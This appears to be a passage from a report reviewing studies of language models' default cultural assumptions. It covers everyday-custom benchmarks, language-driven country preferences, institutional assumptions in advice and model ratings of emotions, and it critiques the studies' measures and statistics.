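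Users rarely tell a chatbot where they live, what their families expect or how religious they are, so the model has to fill in the gaps. If its default assumptions fit a typical Finn, a woman in Amman who asks in English how to tell her parents about a job abroad may get advice that suits a Finn. A survey audit can detect such an assumption when it is large and persists across changes of wording, as the lean towards self-expression does. It can also show whether the assumption shifts between model versions, provided that the auditor fixes the prompts in advance, repeats them and reports the refusals.

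It cannot rank two models that lie half a unit apart, and it cannot show whether the woman in Amman will get the Finnish advice. To find out whether she will, an auditor would have to ask each model the survey questions and her question, many times each, and check whether the models that answer the survey like Finns also give her that advice.

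## Experiments on the culture a model chooses when none is named

An auditor can ask a model everyday questions, such as what people eat for breakfast, rather than questions about values, and record whose customs appear in the answers when no country is named. Different answers are correct in different places, so the auditor cannot score accuracy and instead measures how the answers to hundreds of questions are distributed across cultures. This distribution measures the model's default culture, and repeating the questions with a country named measures its steerability.

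### One question at four levels of context

Arora and colleagues built their test, DiSCo, from BLEnD, an earlier collection of questions about daily life around the world. A language model removed the country from each question, and the researchers kept 304 questions on food, family and leisure. Each question has four answer options, each from a different one of twelve cultures: Algeria, Assam, China, Ethiopia, Greece, Indonesia, Northern Nigeria, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Java.

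Six models answered: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemma 3n E4B, Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.2. Most of these are small or inexpensive models, so the results may not hold for the strongest ones. Every question went to each model at four levels of context:

| Level | What the prompt adds to the breakfast question | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing | The default |
| C1 | The user is in West Java | The effect of a location |
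| C2 | The location, and a request for something locally appropriate and familiar | The strongest steering |
| C3 | One fact per option, such as that porridge is common in West Java, but no location | The effect of facts alone |

At C1 and C2, each of the four cultures in a question takes a turn as the user's location.

Models tend to favour certain positions in a list, whatever the options are. The researchers therefore ran every prompt four times and rotated the options, so that each one appeared once as A, B, C and D. At C3 they also rotated the order of the facts. GPT-5.4 Nano chose the option whose fact came first 42 percent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 28 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance.

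### From choices to shares

Some cultures appear in the test twice as often as others, so raw counts would favour them. Arora and colleagues correct for this by dividing the number of times models chose a culture's option by the number of times it was on offer. They then divide each of these rates by the sum of all the rates, so that the shares add up to 1:

share of culture c = (chosen / offered for c) / (sum of chosen / offered over all cultures)

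With three invented cultures, the calculation looks like this:

| Culture | Chosen | Offered | Rate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.90 = 0.56 |
| B | 30 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.90 = 0.33 |
| C | 10 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.11 |

Culture A received 40 of the 80 choices, but its share is 0.56 rather than 0.5 because it had fewer chances to be chosen. The formula does not correct for the popularity of competing options, so culture C's share could be low just because its options appeared next to unusually popular ones.

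If models chose all twelve cultures equally often, each would have a share of 0.083. Shares are hard to picture, so the table below also estimates how often models chose a culture's option when it was available. Models pick one of four options each time, so the twelve rates average roughly 0.25 and add up to about 3, which means that multiplying a share by 3 gives the approximate rate.

| Culture | Default share (C0) | Approximate rate when on offer |
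|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.182 | 55% |
| United States | 0.170 | 51% |
| China | 0.098 | 29% |
| South Korea | 0.097 | 29% |
| Spain | 0.091 | 27% |
| Indonesia | 0.074 | 22% |
| Greece | 0.071 | 21% |
| West Java | 0.056 | 17% |
| Algeria | 0.055 | 17% |
| Assam | 0.047 | 14% |
| Ethiopia | 0.030 | 9% |
| Northern Nigeria | 0.030 | 9% |

The UK and the US together have 35 percent of the total, about twice an even share, while Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria have 3 percent each. All six models show this pattern. DeepSeek V3.2 has the most uneven spread and Gemma 3n E4B the least uneven.

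### Is toast British?

A model that answers "What do people usually have for breakfast?" with toast, the option tagged as British, may be favouring Britain. It may also be answering the question as worded, since the question names no country and people in many countries eat toast. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) points out the same problem in another set of cultural statements, where "tea is popular" is labelled with one country but is true of many.

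So the UK and US may lead partly because their options sound generic. The lead would still be harmful, since a user in Assam would still be offered toast, and British and American habits may sound generic in English because so much English text treats them as normal. But the lead could then reflect a preference for the least specific option rather than for British culture, and a developer would fix those two problems differently.

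Arora and colleagues describe all four options as equally valid, but do not report asking people in the twelve places which ones they consider normal. If people in ten of those places considered toast normal, its British tag would mean little. With such answers, an auditor could recalculate the shares using only options that a single culture recognises as its own. Until someone does this, the 35 percent is weaker evidence of why models choose an option than of which option they choose.

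### Does naming the place help?

Including a location in the prompt helped the six models pick the target culture's option. Random choice would pick it 25 percent of the time. With the location alone (C1), the models picked it between 43 percent (GPT-5.4 Nano) and 57 percent (Llama 3.3 70B) of the time. Adding a request for a familiar local choice (C2) raised the range to between 50 and 66 percent.

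The help was uneven across regions. At C2, models still passed over the Northern Nigerian option 59 percent of the time when the user was in Northern Nigeria. The next highest rates were 52 percent for Ethiopia and 45 percent for Assam.

Arora and colleagues report that steering widened the gap between four favoured cultures (the UK, the US, South Korea and China) and the three neglected ones. The average gap grew from about 0.11 at C0 to 0.17 at C2, and it grew for every model. They conclude that a chatbot that adapts to a user's location would become more biased towards the favoured cultures.

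That conclusion is probably wrong because the two gaps do not seem to be on the same scale. Each culture takes a turn as the target at C2, so a model that always complied would choose all cultures equally often, and the gap in shares would be zero. The models complied about 60 percent of the time. Even if all their other choices had gone to the four favoured cultures, the gap in shares would have been only about 0.12.

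The reported 0.17 makes sense as a gap between compliance rates. The three neglected cultures had an average compliance rate of 48 percent, and adding 17 points gives 65 percent for the favoured four, which fits the overall average of 60. On the same scale, the default gap is about 30 points, much larger than 0.11. Without a location, models chose the favoured cultures' options about 41 percent of the time when offered, and the neglected cultures' options about 11 percent. Steering would then have narrowed the gap to 17 points.

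A second measure, signal lift, seems to have the same fault. It is meant to subtract a culture's default rate from its compliance rate at C1, to show how much naming the location adds. GPT-5.4 Nano complied 42.5 percent of the time, so its lifts should average about 0.175. Yet the lowest lift the researchers report for any model, even for the most neglected culture, is 0.25. They appear to have subtracted the share (0.03 for Northern Nigeria) instead of the rate (about 0.09). When the rate is subtracted, naming the location raises the choice of Northern Nigerian options from about 9 percent to between 28 and 40 percent, and of British options from about 55 percent to between 62 and 76 percent. The location cue therefore seems to help Northern Nigeria more than the UK, though a Northern Nigerian user still gets a local answer much less often than a British user.

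Providing facts without the user's location (C3) barely changed the shares. The UK and US together still had 36 percent, although Ethiopia rose from 3.0 to 4.5 percent. Arora and colleagues take this as a sign that the default is deeply entrenched. A simpler explanation is that the fact that porridge is common in West Java and toast in the UK gives a model no reason to switch from one to the other without the user's location.

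*The Culture Within* (2026) supports this reading. It gave models a statement of a local norm, with or without naming the country it came from. For norms from outside the English-speaking countries, the models complied 61 to 67 percent of the time when the country was not named and 88 to 92 percent when it was. DiSCo never combines the facts with a location, and that combination might have worked much better than either alone.

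Models can also infer where a user comes from but fail to use this in their answers. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, gave models conversations containing hints such as a French shop or phone number, followed by a question about the temperature, price or distance in a picture. After two hints, the models could name the user's country almost perfectly when asked, but they were much worse at answering in that country's units. Telling them to work out the user's background before answering largely closed the gap, at least for the larger models.

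### Conflicts between legitimate values

Some customs conflict with each other. For example, a family can divide its duties by age or by ability, but it is hard to do both. *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas of this kind, about work, family, education and other parts of life.

Every dilemma came with ten answers, one for each of the ten groups of societies in GLOBE, a study of culture and leadership in 62 societies. The answers did not name their culture, and the researchers ordered them so that each group's answer appeared equally often in every position. The model had to choose one answer and explain why.

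All 17 models chose the Nordic answer most often. It received 20.2 percent of choices on average, twice what chance would give. Its share ranged from 16.1 percent for Cohere's Command R to 30.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Germanic Europe followed with 12.4 percent, Sub-Saharan Africa with 11.5 and the English-speaking "Anglo" group with 11.3. Eastern Europe (5.6 percent) and the Middle East and North Africa (5.8 percent) came last. The Nordic answer led in all seven topics, most clearly on family matters.

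The result recalls the survey positions near Finland and Sweden, but an OpenAI reasoning model wrote the Nordic answers, along with the other nine answers to each dilemma, from descriptions of the GLOBE groups. Human reviewers then checked that each answer would seem reasonable in its group, did not reveal its culture and differed from the other nine. If the description of Nordic values tends to produce moderate, cooperative advice, chatbots may favor it for its tone. The experiment therefore supports the claim that models prefer egalitarian advice that seeks consensus, but Rahman and Salam did not test whether Nordic people would give that advice.

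Sub-Saharan Africa's third place also needs careful interpretation, since Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria come last in DiSCo. The two results are compatible because the options are so different that a model can favor advice about solidarity while rarely choosing a Nigerian breakfast.

### Letting the model choose the place

Both experiments described so far limit the model to prewritten options. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) removes the options. Its dataset, CROQ, contains 1,320 questions, such as what values shape family life, in 24 languages. No prompt names a place, and each ends with the instruction "Be brief. Choose yourself the place."

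Eight models answered, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3.2. Most of the eight are at least a generation behind current models. An LLM judge listed the places in each answer. In a check of 264 answers, the judge identified the country correctly 98 percent of the time, though the check covered only English, Spanish, Catalan and Basque.

The language of the prompt had the largest effect. Depending on the model, between 43 percent (Command R) and 78 percent (GPT-4o-mini) of answers concerned a country where that language is official. By language, the share was 31 percent for English prompts, 36 percent for Russian and 83 percent for Assamese. Models also named a narrower range of countries when prompted in languages with less text on the web. On average, a model named 157 different countries or regions in English and 38 in Amharic.

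For a small language, this is usually a sensible guess. Someone who asks in Basque about traditional dances may well want to hear about Basque ones. The guess works less well for people who are far from where their language is official, such as an Assamese speaker in London who asks how schools work.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAKIEVAL*, found a similar pull without telling models to choose a place. They asked for short texts on topics such as a person having dinner, then used Wikidata, a public database, to look up the dishes, books and clothes in those texts. A small Llama 3 model mentioned more Turkish items when prompted in Turkish and more Japanese items when prompted in Japanese. When it was prompted in English, however, only 0.4 percent of the items were American, while about 4 percent were Italian.

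### How strong is the preference for Japan?

When Fernandez de Landa and colleagues excluded countries where the prompt's language is official, the models mentioned Japan most often, with about 13,300 mentions to 9,500 for the United States. Five of the eight models named Japan more often than the United States, and two did the reverse. The eighth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, named each 1,493 times.

This comparison favors Japan because it excludes mentions of the United States in English answers but includes mentions of Japan in them. The study excludes the former because it codes English as an official language of the United States. Japanese prompts have the opposite effect, but a much smaller one. Without the English and Japanese prompts, Japan's lead shrinks to about 10,400 mentions against 8,800, and each country leads in eleven of the remaining 22 languages.

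Even in English, the models mentioned Japan more often than the United States (2,893 times to 2,028) when left to pick a country. The ranking varies by topic, with Japan third or fourth on politics and history and the United States first on geography and the economy.

### When the preference appears in training

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, which produces a base model. They then train it to behave like an assistant. This second stage usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example questions and good answers.

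Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions, in English only. They report that post-training sharply increases the focus on both Japan and the United States. Part of that increase arises because base models often gave no usable answer. Among eight pairs of models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, the base versions left an average of 243 of the 1,320 questions unanswered, compared with 13 for the post-trained versions. Per 100 answered questions, mentions of Japan rose from about 14 to 26, while mentions of the United States fell from 28 to 26.

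The OLMo models, whose developers also publish the intermediate versions, show what happens during supervised fine-tuning itself. The table gives mentions per hundred answered questions, calculated from the published counts:

| Model | Japan, before | Japan, after | United States, before | United States, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 5 | 12 | 8 | 49 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 5 | 28 | 19 | 30 |
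| OLMo 3 7B | 5 | 32 | 26 | 17 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 5 | 37 | 26 | 17 |

Mentions of Japan rose in all four models, and most of the change happened before the later steps of training. Mentions of the United States rose sharply in the OLMo 2 models and fell in the OLMo 3 models. Fine-tuning therefore seems to concentrate the answers on a few countries, but which country gains most depends on the model.

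A base model needs a different prompt, with worked examples, because it has not learned to follow instructions. The researchers checked whether the difference in prompts explained the result by giving three finished OLMo models the base model's prompt, and the main preferences remained. They did not examine the fine-tuning examples, so nobody can yet say what in them favours Japan. Counting how often the examples mention Japan when the question does not ask about it could help answer this.

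### Why the experiments find different defaults

Models most often choose the UK and the US in DiSCo, the Nordic countries in CCD-Bench, and Japan in CROQ. The results differ partly because Japan is not among the twelve cultures that models can choose from in DiSCo.

But leaving Japan out of CROQ would not reproduce DiSCo's ranking. The United Kingdom comes first in DiSCo, yet CROQ's 10,560 English replies mention it only 323 times, about as often as Brazil or Mexico. Models that rarely pick Britain when they have to name a country often pick the option with a hidden British tag. This fits the explanation that models choose generic options, such as toast, because they sound ordinary, and it is the best evidence so far for that explanation. The evidence is indirect because the two experiments used different questions and mostly different models.

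The tasks also require different kinds of answers. "Choose yourself the place" prompts the model to find a good example, and Japan may be a popular one because so many people find its customs distinctive. A teacher can likewise use Japan to illustrate a lesson on etiquette without assuming that the pupils are Japanese. DiSCo's question about what people usually eat instead requires a typical answer.

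Listing the answer options also affects the results. When the prompt named the country, the models in *The Culture Within* picked the culturally appropriate option 76 to 87 percent of the time. When they wrote their own answers, 58 to 75 percent fitted the culture. A forced-choice test can therefore overstate how well a model adapts for its users.

A single model can have several cultural defaults. Miao and colleagues asked models about pictures without any hint of where the user lived. The models' guesses about the user's country were mostly "unknown", but when they named a country, it was most often the United States. They usually gave measurements in metric units, which few Americans use, but prices in dollars. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used dollars every time. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) reports a similar mixture. When no culture was named, metaphors for time and death were closer to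 American ones than to those of some other cultures, but metaphors for success were closer to those of some non-American cultures than to American ones.

A claim that a model "defaults to American culture" is therefore incomplete without the task, the language and the available options. Users rarely ask a chatbot to choose from four breakfasts or to pick a country, so an auditor who wants to know what answers they will get should use prompts that resemble their requests.

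### Answers that assume the wrong country's rules

A user can ignore a wrong breakfast suggestion but may not notice when a chatbot gives them another country's tax rules. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) cites a report of Canadian accountants correcting AI advice that applied American tax rules to their clients. It also cites a guide to British employment disputes that warns of chatbots using foreign law and missing tribunal deadlines.

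The experiment used 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as unemployment insurance, without naming a country. Seven models received each prompt in English and Chinese: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. Each prompt was run three ways, with no further instruction, with a request to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give a single best answer. A bilingual annotator labelled each of the 2,520 replies by the country whose institutions it assumed. A second person labelled 150 of the replies and agreed with the first annotator on 83 percent.

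When the models had to give a single answer, 74.5 percent of the English replies assumed American institutions and 53.3 percent of the Chinese replies assumed Chinese institutions. Every model, whether American or Chinese, gave more American answers when prompted in English and more Chinese answers when prompted in Chinese.

Without any added instruction, about 24 percent of English replies assumed American institutions, while most compared several countries or stayed general. About 51 percent of Chinese replies assumed Chinese institutions, and telling the models to give one answer hardly changed that figure. A developer who tested only in English and without extra instructions would conclude that the models are fairly careful, and would miss how often they assume China when replying in Chinese.

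A model that assumes a question in Chinese is about Chinese law will be right more often than if it assumed any other country's law, because most people who write in Chinese live in China. The people for whom it is wrong include immigrants and international students, who are often the least familiar with local rules and the least able to spot the mistake. A Chinese speaker in Germany who loses her job could read a fluent explanation of China's unemployment insurance and lose weeks trying to apply to an office that does not exist in Germany.

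These questions, unlike those about breakfast, have a right answer once the model knows where the user lives. Wang and Suresh recommend that the model ask, or say at the start which country its answer covers. Answering takes the user a few seconds, but a chatbot that asked before every reply would soon become tiresome. Wang and Suresh did not test these remedies, or measure whether users notice when an answer assumes the wrong country and whether they act on the advice.

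Their prompts also give less context than most real questions. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on English questions that people had actually asked chatbots. An LLM judge flagged about 9 percent of replies for assuming American laws, institutions or norms although the question gave no sign of a country. Web search reduced the rate for Gemini but not overall.

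The 9 percent could be too low, because the judge missed a quarter of the problems that human annotators found, across all the types it checked for. The figure also includes replies to Americans, for whom the American answer was right.

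## Experiments comparing model emotions with human emotion data

Someone who fails an exam may feel ashamed, angry or both, and may show neither. Psychologists have recorded how people in several countries react, and auditors can compare a model's answers with those records, though no single reaction is correct. Auditors first have to decide whether to ask the model what people feel, what they show to others, or what they would like to feel, because cultures differ on all three.

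### From psychology to audit criteria

Psychologists distinguish socially engaging emotions, which connect a person with others, from socially disengaging emotions, which set the person apart. *Cultural Differences in Emotion Suppression in Belgian and Japanese Couples* gives friendly feelings and guilt as examples of engaging emotions, and pride and anger as examples of disengaging ones. Valence doesn't capture this distinction, since friendliness and pride are both pleasant. An auditor can have a model rate both kinds of emotion for people from two countries, then check whether the ratings differ between the countries in the same way as real people's ratings.

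Display rules are a culture's norms about which emotions people may show, and when. *Cultural differences in the relations between expressive flexibility and life satisfaction* gives the example of suppressing a laugh when the boss makes a mistake. Because the employee feels amused but hides it, auditors studying display rules have to ask what a person would show and to whom.

Cultures also value different emotional states, as the German and American sympathy cards illustrate. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which Western cultures favoured excitement and East Asian cultures favoured calm. Both states are pleasant but differ in arousal, so an auditor can test for this difference by counting how often a model's answers fall into each quadrant of the valence-arousal map.

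Auditors can easily oversimplify these criteria. *Who Emphasizes Positivity?* (Senft, Campos and colleagues, 2021) describes *simpatía*, a Latin American ideal that stresses the benefits of positive emotion for relationships and the costs of negative emotion. But Hernandez and colleagues review evidence that Latin Americans also accept negative emotions, including accounts of Indigenous South American groups who cry while singing and dancing with joy at the burial of young children. An audit that rewarded a model for portraying every Mexican as cheerful would miss this acceptance of negative emotion.

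### One questionnaire for 598 people and six models

*Emotionally expressive interdependence in Latin America* (Salvador, Idrovo Carlier and colleagues, 2024) provides the human data for the most detailed of these audits. In its first study, 198 European Americans, 197 Mexicans and 203 Chileans rated how strongly they would express twelve emotions in each of four situations, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very strongly). The situations were doing well in an exam, doing badly in an exam, hearing good news about friends or family, and hearing bad news about them.

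The Latin Americans expressed more pleasant engaging emotions, especially when something bad had happened to others. The European Americans tended more towards pride and similar emotions, especially after a personal success. Shinobu Kitayama, one of the researchers, argues in the University of Michigan's *Emotional expression is about fostering connections, not asserting individuality* (2023) that psychologists may have taken a Western view for granted by treating emotional expression as a display of individual passion.

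A second study added Colombians and Japanese. The Japanese expressed pleasant emotions less than the other groups but expressed guilt and shame more. Psychologists usually describe both Japan and Latin America as collectivist, so an auditor who applied a single "collectivist" criterion to both would misjudge at least one of them.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave the questionnaire from the first study to six models: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Phi 4, Mistral 7B, Qwen 3 32B and a small OpenAI model, which appears in the paper as GPT-4o-mini in one place and o4-mini in another. All are older or smaller than the strongest models of late 2026. The researchers prompted each model to imagine that it could feel emotions and to answer as a persona, such as a Mexican citizen who was born and lives in Mexico. As in the human study, the Mexican and Chilean versions were in Spanish.

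Each prompt asked for one emotion in one situation, so there were 48 prompts per persona. The researchers ran each prompt 190 times because pilot tests suggested that this sample size gave stable results. This produced 164,160 ratings. The main comparisons use eight emotions and leave out calm, happy, unhappy and elated, which are neither engaging nor disengaging.

The table shows how many of the six models reproduced each human pattern. The last column comes from a repeat of the experiment with English prompts for the Mexican and Chilean personas.

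| Pattern in the human data | Models matching, Spanish prompts | Models matching, English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Latin Americans express engaging emotions more than disengaging ones | 6 | 6 |
| European Americans express disengaging emotions more than engaging ones | 0 | 0 |
| Among pleasant emotions, both groups express engaging ones more | 6 | 6 |
| That gap is larger for Latin Americans | 0 | 4 |
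| Among unpleasant emotions, both groups express disengaging ones more | 5 | 5 |
| That gap is larger for European Americans | 2 | 4 |
| Latin Americans are more expressive overall | 2 | 5 |
| Both groups express pleasant emotions more than unpleasant ones | 6 | 6 |

The paper also gives each model an overall score, but these scores are unreliable. The caption refers to nine hypotheses but the table lists eight, and the totals for Phi and Qwen do not match the sums of their rows.

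A second error, which could matter more, is that the paper's table of emotions labels anger as engaging and guilt as disengaging. This contradicts the paper's own text, the study by Salvador and colleagues, and the study of Belgian and Japanese couples. The discussion of the results treats guilt as engaging, so the mistake is probably only in the table. But if the researchers used the wrong labels in their calculations, the results on unpleasant emotions would be wrong, and those in the first two rows might be too. The results on pleasant emotions and overall expressiveness would not be affected.

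### Americans who are too friendly

All six models reversed the pattern for European Americans. This is surprising because models usually contain more information about the United States than about Mexico or Chile.

The reversal arose because the researchers pooled pleasant and unpleasant emotions. Among the European Americans, friendliness and closeness were slightly ahead of pride and self-esteem, but anger and frustration were ahead of guilt and shame by a larger margin, so the disengaging emotions came out ahead overall. With invented numbers, if friendliness led by 0.2 points and anger led by 0.6, disengaging emotions would be ahead by 0.2 on average.

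The models showed the opposite balance. If friendliness leads by 1.0 and anger by 0.4, engaging emotions are 0.3 ahead on average. The models rated friendly feelings and closeness highly for every persona, and most models favoured pleasant engaging emotions over unpleasant ones even more strongly for the American persona than for the Latin American ones. So the models mainly exaggerated how warm Americans are, and did not portray them as feeling intense guilt.

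Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that this warmth may come from training that rewards models for pleasing users. They did not test this, but comparing the models with their base versions, as Fernandez de Landa and colleagues did for the preference for Japan, would help show whether it does.

### Why the usual test failed

Salvador and colleagues analysed their data with ANOVA (analysis of variance), which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. People in the same country disagree a lot, so the variation within groups is large. A model given the same prompt 190 times often gives the same rating nearly every time, which leaves almost no variation within a group.

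If a model always rated pride at 5 for the American persona and 4 for the Mexican persona, ANOVA would divide by zero and give an infinite ratio. One of the actual ratios for the OpenAI model was 167,746. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem. In the pride example it would be exactly 1, because every rating would have to move one step along the scale.

The Wasserstein distance gives the size of a difference but not its direction, so the researchers used the Mann-Whitney U test to check whether the ratings in one set tend to be higher than those in the other. They also reanalysed the human data this way and found the same patterns as before.

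Changing the test solves only part of the problem. The Mann-Whitney test also treats 190 runs of one prompt as 190 independent people, so even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Some of the matches and mismatches in the table may therefore rest on differences too small to notice in practice.

### Answers with too little variety

To measure variety, Bhattacharyya and colleagues calculated how many points on the rating scale a model effectively uses:

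N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers at point i of the scale. N is 1 for a model that always answers 5, 2 for one that splits its answers evenly between 5 and 6, and 6 for one that uses all six points equally. The average N for people was 4.9 for the United States and 5.3 for both Mexico and Chile, while the models averaged 2.8, 3.3 and 3.2. The models' ratings also resembled each other (an average correlation of 0.72) more than they resembled people's (0.47), so pooling several models would be a poor substitute for a human sample.

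The comparison of variety is somewhat unfair to the models, because the human figure reflects about 200 different people per country, while the model received the same short description 190 times. One person answering the same question 190 times would also be repetitive. A fairer test would vary the persona's age, home town and temperament.

Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, did not solve the problem. Most models barely changed. Qwen's answers for the American persona became about as varied as people's but matched fewer of the human patterns. According to the paper's appendix, the OpenAI model accepts only its default temperature, yet its score fell by one point in this test. A one-point change may therefore just be the difference between two runs.

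### Spanish, English and a forced choice

Switching the Mexican and Chilean prompts from Spanish to English brought several models closer to the human data. The researchers conclude that the models can access their knowledge of Latin American culture more easily in English. Another possible explanation is that the models use the rating scale differently in the two languages. In the original set-up, the American persona answered in English and the others in Spanish, so such a difference would look like a difference between cultures.

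In the table, only rows comparing Latin Americans with European Americans changed. This fits the explanation, but most of the other rows had little or no room to improve. Running the American persona in Spanish as well would separate the effects of language and nationality.

The format of the question also mattered. In a forced-choice version in English, the models had to pick the more expressive of two personas. Four of the six picked the Latin American persona more than half the time. Qwen did so only 2 percent of the time, although it had rated the Latin American personas as more expressive. When the models had to choose between an engaging and a disengaging emotion for the American persona, Gemini picked the engaging one 45 percent of the time and the others between 54 and 69 percent. Most models still showed the excess warmth, but several were close to an even split.

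All these results concern how a model plays a person from a given country, not how much warmth it shows to an American user.

### The same scene in seven languages

To build CEDAR, the test of emotional reactions to scenes, Dai and colleagues began with about 42,000 short scenes, which GPT-4.5 wrote from existing collections of customs and moral judgements. Another model removed phrases that revealed the emotion. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.5 then labelled the scenes in the role of native speakers of Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili.

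The researchers discarded scenes that received the same label in every language and scenes where the three models' labels disagreed within a language. From the rest, they chose the scenes whose labels were spread most widely across the quadrants. This left 1,166 text scenes and 400 scenes with a picture, or 10,962 test items across seven languages. Native speakers then chose one of fourteen emotions for each item, and the scoring uses only their labels.

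Some of the differences between languages are easy to recognise. When relatives greet each other with kisses on the cheek, the label is happiness in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili, and embarrassment in Chinese and Japanese. Secretly playing games at work is labelled amusing in every language except Japanese, where it is labelled embarrassing.

CEDAR's selection method leaves out cultural differences that all three models miss, which are the ones an auditor would most like to find. If Hindi and Spanish speakers would react differently to a scene but the models predicted the same reaction, native speakers never saw it. Two of the three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also among the 17 models tested.

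Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average accuracy, at 47 percent on the text scenes and 41 percent on those with pictures. Random guessing would score about 7 percent. Most models did best in English. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 62 percent on the English text scenes and 30 percent on the Japanese ones. Embarrassment is the correct label for 326 of the 1,166 Japanese text scenes, so always answering "embarrassment" would score 28 percent, almost as much as Claude.

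### Counting answers by quadrant

Accuracy does not show which way a model errs. For this, Dai and colleagues calculate a bias for each quadrant of the valence-arousal map:

bias = (model's labels in the quadrant − native speakers' labels in the quadrant) / all scenes × 100%

Here is an invented example with 200 scenes:

| Quadrant | Native speakers | Model | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: pleasant, high arousal | 50 | 70 | +10% |
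| II: unpleasant, high arousal | 30 | 50 | +10% |
| III: unpleasant, low arousal | 60 | 20 | −20% |
| IV: pleasant, low arousal | 60 | 60 | 0% |

This model labels quiet unhappiness as livelier emotions. The four figures always add up to zero, because every label missing from one quadrant appears in another. The model can have zero bias in a quadrant and still give wrong answers, since the 60 scenes it places in quadrant IV could be entirely different from the 60 that native speakers place there.

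The models generally chose high-arousal emotions too often and low-arousal ones too rarely. On the text scenes, GPT-4o leaned towards quadrant I (+14.2 percent) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards quadrant II (+10.6 percent). Biases were close to zero in English and much more scattered in Arabic and Swahili, so the models' default mix of emotions resembles that of English speakers.

The largest consistent gap was in Japanese. Native speakers placed 34 percent of the text scenes in quadrant III, mostly as embarrassment, while the models placed only about 14 percent there, a bias of around −20 percentage points. Vocabulary may explain some of this gap, because the Japanese option, *hazukashisa*, also covers shame and shyness and so fits more situations than "embarrassment" does.

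Japanese instructions did not help either. On the Japanese scenes with pictures, Gemma 3 27B scored 30 percent with Japanese instructions, 44 percent with English ones and 39 percent with Arabic ones. Dai and colleagues suspect that matching the languages strengthens stereotypes. However, the instructions include the list of fourteen emotions, so translating them may also have changed the words the model could choose from. Keeping the list in Japanese and translating only the rest would show which explanation is right.

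### What a majority label erases

CEDAR accepts only one answer per language, so it amounts to seven separate ground-truth checks. If three Japanese speakers find a scene embarrassing and two find it amusing, a model that answers "amusement" gets no credit. Of the 8,162 text items, 6,477 (79 percent) had a valid minority label.

Five people are also too few to establish what most speakers feel when opinion is divided. Suppose that 60 percent of speakers would choose embarrassment and 40 percent amusement. Most of a random group of five would choose amusement 32 percent of the time. Two languages with this split would receive different labels 43 percent of the time, and the benchmark would record a cultural difference that does not exist.

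Most scenes are probably less evenly divided than that. Dai and colleagues had two more native speakers per language label a sample, and these labels agreed well with the originals. Krippendorff's alpha for the text scenes was between 0.79 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

The researchers also rescored four models on the text scenes, accepting the two most common labels. Claude's large deficit in Japanese almost disappeared, with scores of 0.63 in English and 0.58 in Japanese, but GPT-4o still had a clear gap, with 0.76 and 0.59. The researchers' claim that the gap between languages persisted is therefore only partly true. The new scores are F1 scores, which combine missed and false labels, so they are not directly comparable with the accuracy figures, but they suggest that many of Claude's "wrong" Japanese answers were ones that some Japanese speakers had also given.

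A majority label also hides who is in the minority. In one scene, people enjoy a spicy meal containing pork, and the Arabic label is disgust. That may reflect the religion of most Arabic speakers, but an Arabic-speaking Christian may enjoy the meal. Publishing the individual votes, and recruiting enough people to estimate the share who give each answer, would let auditors compare whole sets of answers, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues do.

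### Depression in body and mind

Cultural differences in expressing emotion can affect medical care. In one study of depressed patients, 60 percent of Malaysian Chinese presented with bodily symptoms, compared with 13 percent of white Australians. The most widely accepted explanation is that where mental illness carries a heavy stigma, it is safer to mention tiredness or pain than despair. On this account, patients are applying a display rule to illness.

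*Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (Sakai, An and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models reproduce this difference. The researchers told each model that it was a person with depression from the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, China or India, and asked it to choose one, three or five symptoms from a list of five bodily (somatic) and nine psychological ones. Some prompts only named the country, while others also told the model to consider its cultural background. The researchers ran each version 100 times on GPT-4o and four small open-weight models.

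Their measure is a subtraction:

alignment = share of somatic symptoms for Eastern personas − share for Western personas

When GPT-4o chose one symptom and had to consider the persona's background, 73 percent of the Eastern personas' choices were somatic, compared with 38 percent of the Western ones. This gave an alignment of +0.35, in line with the clinical studies. But with English prompts, only 3 of 30 combinations of model and prompt had a positive alignment, and most of the rest were close to zero. The models mostly failed to distinguish the two groups, and seldom reversed the clinical pattern by much.

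One reason is that the models mostly chose fatigue and depressed mood, followed by loss of interest, regardless of country. They almost never chose suicidal thoughts in English, possibly because of safety training. When a model picks a single symptom, the result depends largely on whether it picks fatigue, which counts as somatic, or depressed mood, which does not.

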